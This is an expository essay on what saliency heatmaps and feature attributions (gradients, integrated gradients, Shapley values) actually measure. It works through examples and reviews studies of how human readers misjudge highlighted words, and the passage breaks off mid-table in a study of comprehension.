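# What saliency explanations say and what their readers understand

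## What a saliency explanation says and what it takes to understand it

A saliency explanation is a display that marks which parts of an input mattered to a particular output of a machine-learning model. It is usually a coloured overlay on a photograph, or a band of colour behind each word of a sentence, with deeper colour for words that mattered more. People want these displays because the models, especially deep neural networks, are too large and complex for anyone to work out the reason for an output from their internal numbers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had in mind both doctors who want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis and developers looking for faults in a network.

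Much of the research on these displays is about whether the marked parts really drove the model's output. Researchers have paid less attention to the person who receives the explanation, called the explainee. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) observed that work on language models generally assumes the explainee reads the display as intended, and they doubted that assumption. To test whether people read a heatmap correctly, we first need to know what a correct reading would be, which depends on where the colours come from.

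### What the scores measure

The colours in a saliency explanation show the scores from a feature attribution, a function that takes a model and one input and scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. These parts, or features, may be words, pixels or points in a time series. The definition doesn't specify what "influence" means, and the main families of methods define it differently.

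Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", changes as each pixel changes. This rate is the pixel's gradient. If it is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. They kept the size of the gradient and dropped its sign, so their maps show how strongly the score responds to each pixel but not in which direction.

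Sensitivity near the input can be a poor guide to what produced the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x a score of 0, although x is the only thing that took the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, gets round the flat region by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any content (a black image, for instance). It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

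IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Each score is then a share of the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline, and the scores add up to the whole difference, F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the contrast with a toy model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound adds far more capital in the second investment. But if the person has put 1,000 pounds into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100, measured from a baseline of zero. Both rankings are correct, and a reader who sees only that one input is shaded darker than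 the other cannot tell which ranking the shading shows.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them, with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Write N for the set of all n features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

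φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in output when feature i is added to the features in S. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also describes the score more simply, as the average change in output when feature i is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. These scores, too, add up to the difference between the full output and the starting value. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, no other additive scheme satisfies a short list of properties they considered desirable.

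That result does not settle which family to use. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while Shapley values give each variable one half. They found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. After surveying the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly conclude that every such method depends on choices about what absence means, what the comparison point is, or how credit is passed through the network, and that a heatmap has no definite meaning unless those choices are stated. The differences can be substantial in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

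### A two-word review

Negation illustrates what the scores contain. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses the "not" in a scathing film review to argue against scoring a word on its own, since "not" mostly changes the effect of other words. Suppose an invented model rates reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It outputs 0.50 with no words, 0.40 for "not", 0.90 for "good" and 0.10 for "not good". The two words can be added in only two orders.

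| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| "good" first | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 | 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two averages sum to −0.40, exactly the change in output from 0.50 to 0.10. A reader can therefore say that, compared with an empty review and averaged over the two orders, "not" lowered the output by 0.45 and "good" raised it by 0.05.

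The Shapley value of +0.05 for "good" is the average of two large effects that nearly cancel, +0.40 and −0.30, so a reader can't conclude from it that the word hardly matters to this model. On its own, "good" raises the output by 0.40. Next to "not", it lowers the output from 0.40 to 0.10. A method that scores each word by removing it from the full text would therefore give "good" −0.30 and "not" −0.80. Neither method is wrong. According to *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), removal measures how necessary a word is in the full context, while a Shapley allocation divides up the total change. The paper also describes two different cases in which both words get a Shapley value of 1. In one, the two words add 2 to the output only when both are present. In the other, either word alone adds the full 2 and the second adds nothing.

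Nobody can therefore work out the model's behaviour from the scores. Imagine a second model that outputs 0.50 when neither word is present, 0.05 for "not", 0.55 for "good" and 0.10 for "not good". Here each word has a fixed effect regardless of the other, and "good" really does make little difference. The Shapley values are again −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", so the two models would have identical heatmaps.

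*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a more troubling example. An invented admissions rule uses only an applicant's gender and choice of department, and admits people when the two have opposite codes (+1 and −1). The rule rejects a woman who applies to the department coded +1 but admits a man who applies there. Yet when both features average zero, SHAP gives gender and department a score of 0 each, because the effect of gender alone and its effect in combination with department cancel. An auditor who took a zero to mean that the rule ignores gender would approve a rule that discriminates.

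The scores do not record the interaction separately. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show synergy or redundancy between features, and points to interaction indices, which score sets of features, as the remedy. For "not" and "good", the index is v(both) − v("not") − v("good") + v(nothing). It is −0.70 in the first review model and 0 in the second, so this one extra number would distinguish them. An ordinary heatmap has only one colour per word, so it cannot show this number.

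*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features relevant to a prediction can receive a Shapley value of 0 while irrelevant features receive a nonzero value. It concludes that decision-makers who use the values to measure importance should expect to be misled. That seems right as a warning about the word "importance", though less so as a criticism of the arithmetic. The +0.05 is a correct average, but a reader can go wrong by taking it to settle whether the model uses the word.

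The Shapley value also depends on the comparison point. If the model had returned 0.70 for the empty review, with the other three outputs unchanged, the Shapley value of "good" would be −0.05 instead of +0.05. The analyst chooses what counts as "empty", and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that every choice has a drawback. Filling in the missing features without regard to the remaining ones means running the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Even a review consisting only of the word "not" is rather unusual. Filling them in realistically requires modeling how features occur together, and a feature with no direct effect on the output can then receive credit because it predicts a feature that does have one.

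### Faithful, plausible, understood

Once the analyst has made these choices sensibly and produced a heatmap, one might want to know three separate things about it. Researchers have often failed to distinguish them.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a standard treatment of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Comprehension is the information that the explainee takes from the explanation and that does follow from the scores.

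Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly and compare it with the heatmap. Researchers use proxies instead. One is erasure, which tests whether deleting the highest-scoring words changes the output and deleting the lowest-scoring words leaves it unchanged. The "not good" scores pass the first half of this test, since deleting "not" moves the output from 0.10 to 0.90. They do badly on the second half, because deleting the supposedly negligible "good" shifts the output by 0.30. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of heatmaps to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they do not endorse and which negation breaks. They would rather have researchers describe degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks and kinds of input, than classify explanations as faithful or not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with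 Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and results that can vary between tasks and models.

Each of the three properties can fail while the other two hold.

An explanation can be plausible and well understood but false of the model. A developer could colour the words of a review using a dictionary of emotional terms, making "awful" dark and "the" pale, without ever consulting the model. Readers would find this convincing and could report quite accurately which words are marked and how strongly, even though the model may have relied on the reviewer's name. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one in a courtroom, where a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

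An explanation can also be faithful and well understood but implausible. If a model relies on the full stop at the end of a sentence, a faithful heatmap will colour the full stop. The reader understands that the full stop mattered to the model but finds this absurd. For a developer, this may be the most useful kind of explanation, since it exposes a fault. Schuff and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they gave the words in their main experiment random scores, because a score should reflect the model's reasoning, which might not make sense.

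In the remaining case, people misread an explanation that is both faithful and plausible. In the second review model, each word has a fixed effect and the two scores fully explain the output. Nobody would be surprised to see "not" dark and "good" pale, but a reader can still misjudge the amounts or what they are relative to. Schuff and colleagues point out that such discrepancies can arise even when the scores are entirely faithful, and they found that readers' judgements shift with the length of a word, which the colours do not encode.

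Evidence about one property is therefore weak evidence about the others. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility; as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation than without it does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve even though every heatmap misrepresented which words the model relied on.

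The word "calibrated" can also cause confusion, because it can describe either the scores or the reading. Scores are calibrated when they have a well-defined scale. Shapley values and integrated gradients are in units of the model's output, so a score of 0.05 means 0.05 of those units, and the scores sum to a known difference. Raw gradients have no such total. A reading is calibrated when the importance a person perceives follows only the scores shown, so that two words of the same colour get the same rating whatever their length or meaning. Schuff and colleagues use this second sense in the phrase "better-calibrated understanding".

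People can read saliency scores accurately even when the scores are meaningless, and can misread meaningful ones. The scores in Schuff and colleagues' main experiment were random and contained no information about any model, but the researchers could still measure how closely people's ratings followed them. Conversely, a reader's ratings may vary with word length even when the scores have meaningful units. The display can also lose the units. In a later experiment, Schuff and colleagues normalised integrated gradients before colouring the words, and after a step like that a given shade of red need not stand for any fixed amount of output.

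A reader can read a saliency score accurately without understanding the explanation. For example, someone who sees the pale tint on "good" may rate the word's importance near the bottom of the scale, in line with its score, but then assume that deleting the word would not change the output.

### Where the content can get lost

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, say the promise of feature attributions depends on two links. The explanation must reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy must carry over into human understanding. The literature on the first link is large, but they argue that few studies have tested the second directly. The second link has several steps, and the "not good" example can go wrong at each of them.

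The reader must first see the display. A score of +0.05 gives a very faint tint, and comments in Schuff and colleagues' study suggest that people draw a sharp line between a very light colour and what looks like no colour, even though the scores differ only slightly. The reader must also see whether the tint for "good" is pale red or pale blue, because red usually marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it, a convention Ancona and colleagues describe. If a display shows only the sizes of the scores and not their signs, like the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, the reader cannot learn from it that "not" lowered the rating.

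The reader must next judge how important the word was to the model. Schuff and colleagues asked participants directly for this judgement, on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant, shown a full stop in red, noted the colour but chose 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important. Their own view of what ought to matter lowered the rating.

People draw conclusions about the model from their judgements of how important each word is. A person can go from "+0.05 on average" to "the model ignores this word" even after seeing every colour correctly and rating every word in line with its score.

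The last step is to predict what the model will do with a new input. Researchers test this with forward simulation, the closest thing to a practical check on understanding. Suppose a careful reader of the "not good" heatmap knows the starting value of 0.50 and adds the scores. This reader predicts 0.55 for "good" alone and 0.05 for "not" alone. The first model outputs 0.90 and 0.40, so both predictions are off by 0.35. However, if the reader only has to predict whether the model will classify the text as positive or negative, with a threshold of 0.50, they get both right and appear to understand the model despite missing its main feature, the interaction between the two words.

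Something similar seems to happen with real participants. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a time series, using highlighted regions as the explanation. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above. The steps do not strictly depend on one another, and a person can do well on the last one while holding a false belief about how the model works.

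## How readers judge the importance of highlighted words

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people can read a heatmap over a sentence. They asked participants how important single words had been to a model, then looked for factors other than colour that affected the answers.

### The rating task

In the main study, 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. The words and punctuation marks had red tints of varying strength, which the researchers presented as the explanation of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Participants rated one randomly chosen word in each sentence by answering "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?", and they could add a comment. The researchers dropped 58 of the 7,500 ratings because the word was extremely long or the answer took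 a minute or more.

The study used a fixed-width font, so the coloured area behind a word was proportional to its number of characters. It had no practice round, to test whether ratings drift as people gain experience.

Schuff and colleagues coloured the words using random scores, drawn afresh for each participant. They did not want their results to depend on one attribution method, and random scores cover the whole range of tints evenly. A real sentiment model would probably give "horrible" a high score, so if people rated the word as important, we couldn't easily tell whether they were following the colour or their own view of the word. Random scores make this easier to tell, because "and" is as likely to be dark red as "horrible".

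The drawback is that participants saw many heatmaps that no sensible model would produce. Two further studies tested how well the results generalize. In one, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of German sentences with random colours that supposedly came from a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English review sentences, with integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Only a third of those 9,000 ratings concern the ordinary heatmap, since each person saw 50 sentences in that form and the other 100 with bar charts or adjusted colours.

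In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same task with Wikipedia sentences and another supposed fact-checker. They analysed responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real language model. They mainly studied the effect of neighbouring words, but their data also show which of the earlier effects were replicated.

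### Finding a distortion without a correct answer

A word highlighted in medium red has no correct importance rating, and people differ in how they use a seven-point scale. Schuff and colleagues therefore tested whether readings are calibrated, meaning that long and short words of the same colour get the same rating after adjusting for how each person uses the scale.

Few words match exactly in both colour and every other respect, so comparing them requires a statistical model. The study used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model.

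The ratings are ordinal, which means they have an order but not necessarily equal steps. The model assumes that each rating reflects an impression of importance on a continuous, unobserved scale, called a latent scale. Six thresholds divide this scale into seven ratings. In the English study, the thresholds are −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22, so an impression of 4.2 falls between the third and fourth thresholds and produces a rating of 4.

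"Additive" means that the impression is a sum of separate contributions:

impression = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + a + b × score + noise

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data. Unlike a straight line, it can rise and then fall, and the fitting procedure flattens it towards zero if it does not help predict the ratings. Categorical properties, such as capitalization, get one number per category instead of a curve. The researchers also included a term for each pair of numeric factors, in case the effect of one depends on the other. For example, word length might matter more when the colour is dark.

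"Mixed" refers to *a* and *b*, the random effects, which are specific to a particular person and sentence. One participant may give high ratings to everything (a large *a*), and another may respond more strongly to differences in colour (a large *b*). Without these terms, the habits of a few generous raters might look like an effect of the words.

The noise makes the predictions probabilistic. If the noise follows a logistic curve, as is usual in such models, a word with a predicted impression of 4.2 has about a 28% chance of being rated 5 or higher. A factor that adds one unit to the predicted impression raises this chance to about 51% and the average rating by about half a point.

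Testing for a distortion then means testing whether a curve such as f₂ is distinguishable from a flat line. The test can show that people treat long and short words differently, but not which of them they rate correctly. The same result could mean that readers overrate long words or that they underrate short ones. To correct the colours, Schuff and colleagues later had to choose a reference point. They sampled 10,001 combinations of word and sentence properties and took the one with the median predicted impression, a word of about 25 characters in a sentence of about four words. They describe this reference point as arbitrary but neutral, which seems fair, but whether a word counts as overrated still depends on the reference chosen.

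### What moved the ratings

Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, which rose steadily with the score except very close to the maximum. Several other factors also affected the ratings. The table shows which effects were statistically significant in each data set. The first three columns come from Schuff and colleagues and the last two from Jacovi and colleagues.

| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German facts, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia facts, random scores | Wikipedia facts, SHAP |
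|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |
| Capitalization | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
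| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

Word length is the only irrelevant factor that affected ratings in every study. In the main study, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, they rose and levelled off at about fifteen characters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers take some of the extra coloured area behind a longer word as a sign of extra importance. This would explain the rise but not the fall, which they leave unexplained. Short English reviews presumably contain few very long words, so the fall may not deserve much weight.

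The effect of word length seems to be visual. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the colours with bars in an area separate from the text, and a belief that long words matter more should have survived that change. People could also be responding to meaning, since long words often carry more of it than short ones ("wonderful" is more informative about a review than "of"), but the statistical model allows for sentiment, frequency and grammatical role, which should account for much of this.

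Ratings also rose gradually over the course of the experiment. In the English study they were still rising at the 150th sentence, while in German they levelled off about halfway. Schuff and colleagues think people begin cautiously, to leave room on the scale for stronger colours that might come later. The German sentences were longer, so participants saw more coloured words per sentence and may have settled on how to use the scale sooner. The study with integrated gradients found no significant drift for the plain heatmap, but with only 50 such sentences per person it was less likely to find one. If people do begin cautiously, their use of the 1-to-7 scale changes, but their understanding of the colours may stay the same.

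Words in longer sentences got lower ratings in the first two studies. The proposed reason is that longer sentences show a wider range of tints, and people hesitate to give top ratings when they don't know how dark the colour can get. But the effect did not appear in any of the other three data sets, so it's probably best to treat it as unconfirmed.

A score's rank is its place among the scores in the same sentence. Two words can have the same tint while one is the darkest in its sentence and the other is the third darkest. In three of the five data sets, the higher-ranked word tended to get the higher rating. The comments show people doing this deliberately. One participant counted "4 different levels of highlights", judged the word's to be the third darkest, and gave it a 3. Another gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were in deeper reds.

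The remaining effects seem to come from what readers consider important. In the main study, strongly negative and strongly positive words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as people replacing a hard question (what mattered to the model?) with an easier one (what would matter to me?). The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, because the study tested ten factors at once and the p-value was only 0.0065. In the study with integrated gradients, the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

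I find the results for grammatical role more persuasive, 

because they follow the task. Grammatical role had a significant effect in all three fact-checking data sets and in neither of the review data sets. In the German study, some of the highest ratings went to time expressions such as "today" and numerals such as "one", which are the parts of a sentence that a person checking a fact would look at. Capitalization follows a similar but less reliable pattern. Jacovi and colleagues list it among the effects that came back with both kinds of score, but their own table gives a p-value of 0.71 for SHAP. The fact-checking sentences also differ from the reviews in style and subject, so the task may not be the whole reason.

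Position in the sentence and word frequency each appear once. With this many tests, a single appearance is weak evidence.

### Neighbouring words

The discussion so far has treated each word as if readers took in its colour separately. One participant in the main study, asked to rate "it" in "took care of it", noticed that the word means little outside its phrase. But the blanks between the words had no colour, so the participant concluded that the AI was judging "it" alone and chose a rating of 7.

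Jacovi and colleagues asked whether the colour of one word changes how important people think the next word is. For example, if "New" is dark and "York" is pale, readers might rate "York" as more important because of the dark word beside it. Psychologists call this assimilation, in which a judgement shifts towards its surroundings. "York" would seem less important under the opposite effect, contrast, in which the judgement shifts away from its surroundings.

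The researchers counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they belong to the same smallest grammatical unit and occur together unusually often in Wikipedia. "Ice hockey" qualifies, but "is an" doesn't, because its words often appear together without forming a unit. The researchers then added four terms to the statistical model, one each for left and right neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Each term describes how a word's rating changes with the difference between the neighbour's score and its own, and lets this change depend on how dark the word is.

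| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, outside a phrase | contrast (p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, outside a phrase | contrast (p = 0.049) | no clear effect (p = 0.06) |
| Left, inside a phrase | assimilation (p = 0.038) | no clear effect (p = 0.49) |
| Right, inside a phrase | no clear effect (p = 0.58) | assimilation or contrast (p = 0.01) |

When the scores were random, unrelated neighbours produced contrast, but a left neighbour in the same phrase produced assimilation, at least for words of medium colour. A dark "New", for example, raised the ratings of "York". Jacovi and colleagues connect this with work in social psychology, which found that people tend to assimilate when they attend to the whole of something and to contrast when they attend to its details. Readers may see "New York" as a unit and unrelated neighbours as separate words.

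With SHAP values instead of random scores, only the right neighbour inside a phrase had a significant effect. Readers' importance ratings moved toward the neighbour's score when the word's own score was low (assimilation) and away from it when the word's own score was medium (contrast). The researchers suspect the results differed because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not.

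Jacovi and colleagues count the asymmetry between left and right as confirmed by both experiments. The two sides did differ both times, but the side that mattered inside a phrase switched. Several of the p-values are also close to 0.05, and each experiment included four such tests. For assimilation from the left neighbour, the p-value rises to 0.082 under another measure of what counts as a phrase. They call the study a proof of existence. It gives some reason to believe that neighbours can influence a reader, but a designer could not use it to predict the direction of that influence.

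Assimilation can even bring a reader closer to the truth by accident. In the "not good" review, suppose the dark "not" makes a reader rate "good" as more important than its pale tint indicates. This reader understands the word's role better than someone who follows the colour exactly if the model is the one in which "good" has two large effects that nearly cancel, but worse if it is the one in which "good" does little. The two heatmaps are identical, so the reader can't tell which is the case. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should continue to score single words at all.

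### How large the distortion is

A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. In the main study, the test statistic F is about 729 for the colour and about 4 for word length. F compares an effect with the uncertainty about it, so it does not measure how many points each effect shifted the ratings. Still, both values come from the same ratings, and a gap this large means that people mostly followed the colour.

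The thresholds allow a conversion into rating points. One point on the seven-point scale corresponds to about 2 units of the latent scale in the English study and about 1.7 in the German one. Schuff and colleagues plot the curve for word length without stating its height, but they do give numbers for the German categories:

| German words | Effect on the latent scale | Approximate effect in rating points |
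|---|---|---|
| First letter capitalized, compared with lower case | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| All capitals, compared with lower case | 1.91 | 1.1 |
| Numerals, compared with punctuation | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| Time expressions, compared with punctuation | 1.70 | 1.0 |

The estimate for all capitals has a standard error of 0.96, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about two points.

Suppose that going from white to full red moves a typical rating from 1 to 7. An effect of 0.2 points then equals about 3% of the colour range. It could reverse how readers rank two words with nearly the same tint, but it would not make them rate a pale word like a dark one. An effect of one point equals about 17% of the range, which is harder to dismiss.

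The figure of 729 also overstates how well the heatmap works, because the random scores spread the tints evenly. With integrated gradients, F is about 283 for colour and 4 for word length. In the Wikipedia sentences, F is 581 for colour and 16 for word length with random scores, but only 19 and 4 with SHAP values. The SHAP experiment had fewer participants, which lowers both numbers, but the number for colour fell much further. Presumably many of the SHAP values were close together, which gave many words similar tints. When colours differ little, irrelevant factors account for a larger share of the differences in ratings. This may often happen with real explanations.

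Differences between people may matter more than any of the word-level factors. Nearly every participant needed their own values for a and b in the statistical model, meaning that people differed both in how high they rated words overall and in how strongly they responded to colour. The analysis reasonably removes these differences to isolate the effect of the words, but someone who shows a heatmap to ten colleagues presumably wants them all to understand it the same way. Some of the variation will only reflect different ways of using a rating scale, and we can't tell from these studies how much.

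Older research has the advantage of asking questions with correct answers. Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, studied word clouds, which use font size to show how often a word occurs. Over 12 experiments, 301 participants saw two highlighted words in a cloud and chose the one in the larger font. They first read a tutorial on the difference between font size and the area a word takes up. With English words and the smallest difference in font size, they were right 99.2% of the time when the word in the larger font was also longer, and 86.7% of the time when it was shorter.

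Letter height could distract readers more. In one experiment with made-up words, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing, when the word in the smaller font had the taller letters. Alexander and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people judge font size better than conventional wisdom suggests. Their results fit the heatmap studies rather well. People mostly read the intended signal, but the shape of a word misleads them when the values are close.

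### Which of the effects are mistakes

Readers are mistaken when they judge a word more important because it is longer, since the width of the box around a word doesn't affect how much the word influenced the model's output. It is less clear that the other effects are mistakes.

The task gave no fixed point of comparison to people who judge words relative to one another. A word with a score of 0.2 may have the largest influence in one sentence and a minor influence in another where several words score 0.8. A reader who rates that word 6 in the first sentence and 2 in the second has understood something true about both. The question was how important the word was to the model, without specifying whether importance meant an absolute amount or a share of the total.

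Judging a word's colour relative to the rest of its sentence causes problems when someone compares sentences. Suppose an auditor wants to measure how much a hiring model relies on the word "she" across a hundred applications. In an application where little else is coloured, a pale "she" will stand out, and the auditor may overestimate its influence. Jacovi and colleagues scaled all their SHAP values by the same number, so a given tint meant the same amount in every sentence. A reader who judges tints only within each sentence ignores that information. If the software rescales the colours for each sentence, the reader can't use them to compare amounts across sentences.

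The effects of neighbouring words are harder to defend on these grounds. Someone who judges a word by its share of the total should compare it with all the other words, and has no reason to treat the word on its left differently from the word on its right. It is reasonable to read "New York" as one unit in English, but the explanation gave the two words separate scores.

Then there is the participant who gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. This looks like a failure to read the colour, but it can be perfectly rational. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that a review model relies on full stops and a 70% chance that it relies on "awful". The reader also thinks that explanations are imperfect, and that they colour a word red 80% of the time when the model relies on it and 20% of the time when it does not. After seeing a red full stop, the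 probability that the model relies on it should be

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

For a red "awful", the same calculation gives about 90%. The reader sees both colours correctly but still has good reason to rate the two words differently. Readers have the same reason to give higher ratings to emotional words in reviews and to numerals in factual claims.

In the experiments with random scores, readers who doubted the explanations were right, though they did not know that the colours had nothing to do with any model. A single question about a word's importance to the model mixes what readers see in the display with what they believe about the model. It would help to ask separately how strongly the display marks the word and how much the reader thinks the word mattered. If only the second answer changed with sentiment or grammar, the reader would have understood the explanation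 and doubted it.

However, a reader who doubts that the red full stop matters may miss a real fault in the model.

### Other readers

All of these ratings come from crowdworkers with no stake in the model's decisions. Schuff and colleagues advise others to test heatmaps on their own audience before trusting them. The same five researchers did the follow-up on neighbouring words, and no independent group appears to have repeated the rating task. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, presents both papers under the heading "Heatmaps Considered Harmful". The heading seems stronger than the ratings justify, since nobody in these experiments made a decision that misreading a heatmap could have made worse.

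Studies with other material tend to measure how helpful readers find the highlighting rather than how they judge the words' importance. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) found that the perceived helpfulness of highlighted words in medical documents depended on the type of article and how the display marked the words. Users consistently found bars less useful, but they valued the model's predicted probability in every condition. These results show which displays people like, but someone can find a heatmap helpful and still misjudge what it marks.

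*Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) describes a tool that shades the salient words of a document in yellow. Its designers acknowledge the effect of word length and state that they do not correct for it. This is probably harmless for people who use the shading to find a passage and then read it. It would be riskier for an auditor who has to decide which of two similarly shaded words had more influence on a model.

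## Conclusions that the explanation does not support

People can also draw conclusions about the model that the scores do not support, even when they read every score correctly. A model with a single feature is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose a lender gives an applicant with x credit accounts a score of 10 − (x − 5)², which is highest at five accounts. The lender explains each score by comparing it with five background cases, whose values of x are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their scores are 6, 9, 10, 9 and 6, which average 8. Since x is the only feature, its contribution (its Shapley value) is the applicant's score minus this average.

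| Accounts (x) | Score | Contribution of x | Change in score with one more account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −2 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | 10 | +2 | −1 |
| 6 | 9 | +1 | −3 |
| 7 | 6 | −2 | −5 |

The applicants with three and seven accounts get the same explanation, a contribution of −2. If both conclude that they need more accounts and open one, the applicant with three gains 3 points and the applicant with seven loses 5. Positive contributions are no better as advice. Applicants with four and six accounts both see +1, but another account would help the applicant with four and harm the applicant with six.

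The −2 is correct, but it compares the applicant with the average background case. Advice about opening another account depends on whether the curve rises or falls at the applicant's current number of accounts. The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it can be used to answer. Applicants can use the contribution to see how their number of accounts affected their score compared with the average, but whether to open another account is outside its scope.

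Other kinds of explanation give different information. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the output in a stated way. If the lender approves scores of 9 or more, the applicant with three accounts learns that four would have been enough, and the applicant with seven learns that six would have been. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one applicant's score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Here the curve is the whole parabola, so both applicants can see whether more or fewer accounts would raise their score.

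But the curve does not show how much x contributed to the current score. The curve is flat at x = 5, even though x makes its largest positive contribution there. Someone who knew the background cases could average the curve over them and work out the contribution, but only because x has no other feature to interact with.

### What people infer from a correct explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice the limits of an explanation's scope. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Most (79%) reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant read about a model that uses measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether a person's risk of a chronic disease is high or low.

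The model was either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or a small decision tree. The researchers chose such simple models so that every explanation would be faithful, which meant that an inaccurate explanation could not be the cause of a participant's false conclusion.

Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and a different patient:

- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
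- Decision surface: a plot of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed.
- Counterfactual: a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one patient's prediction.
- Model architecture: the tree itself, or the regression equation with its coefficients.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information that the explanation conveys (explicated information). The other was about related information that it leaves open (unspecified information), so its correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart for the decision tree showed that the model used only three features and ignored insulin, but not whether a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show only the size of each feature's importance, not its direction.

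| Explanation | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
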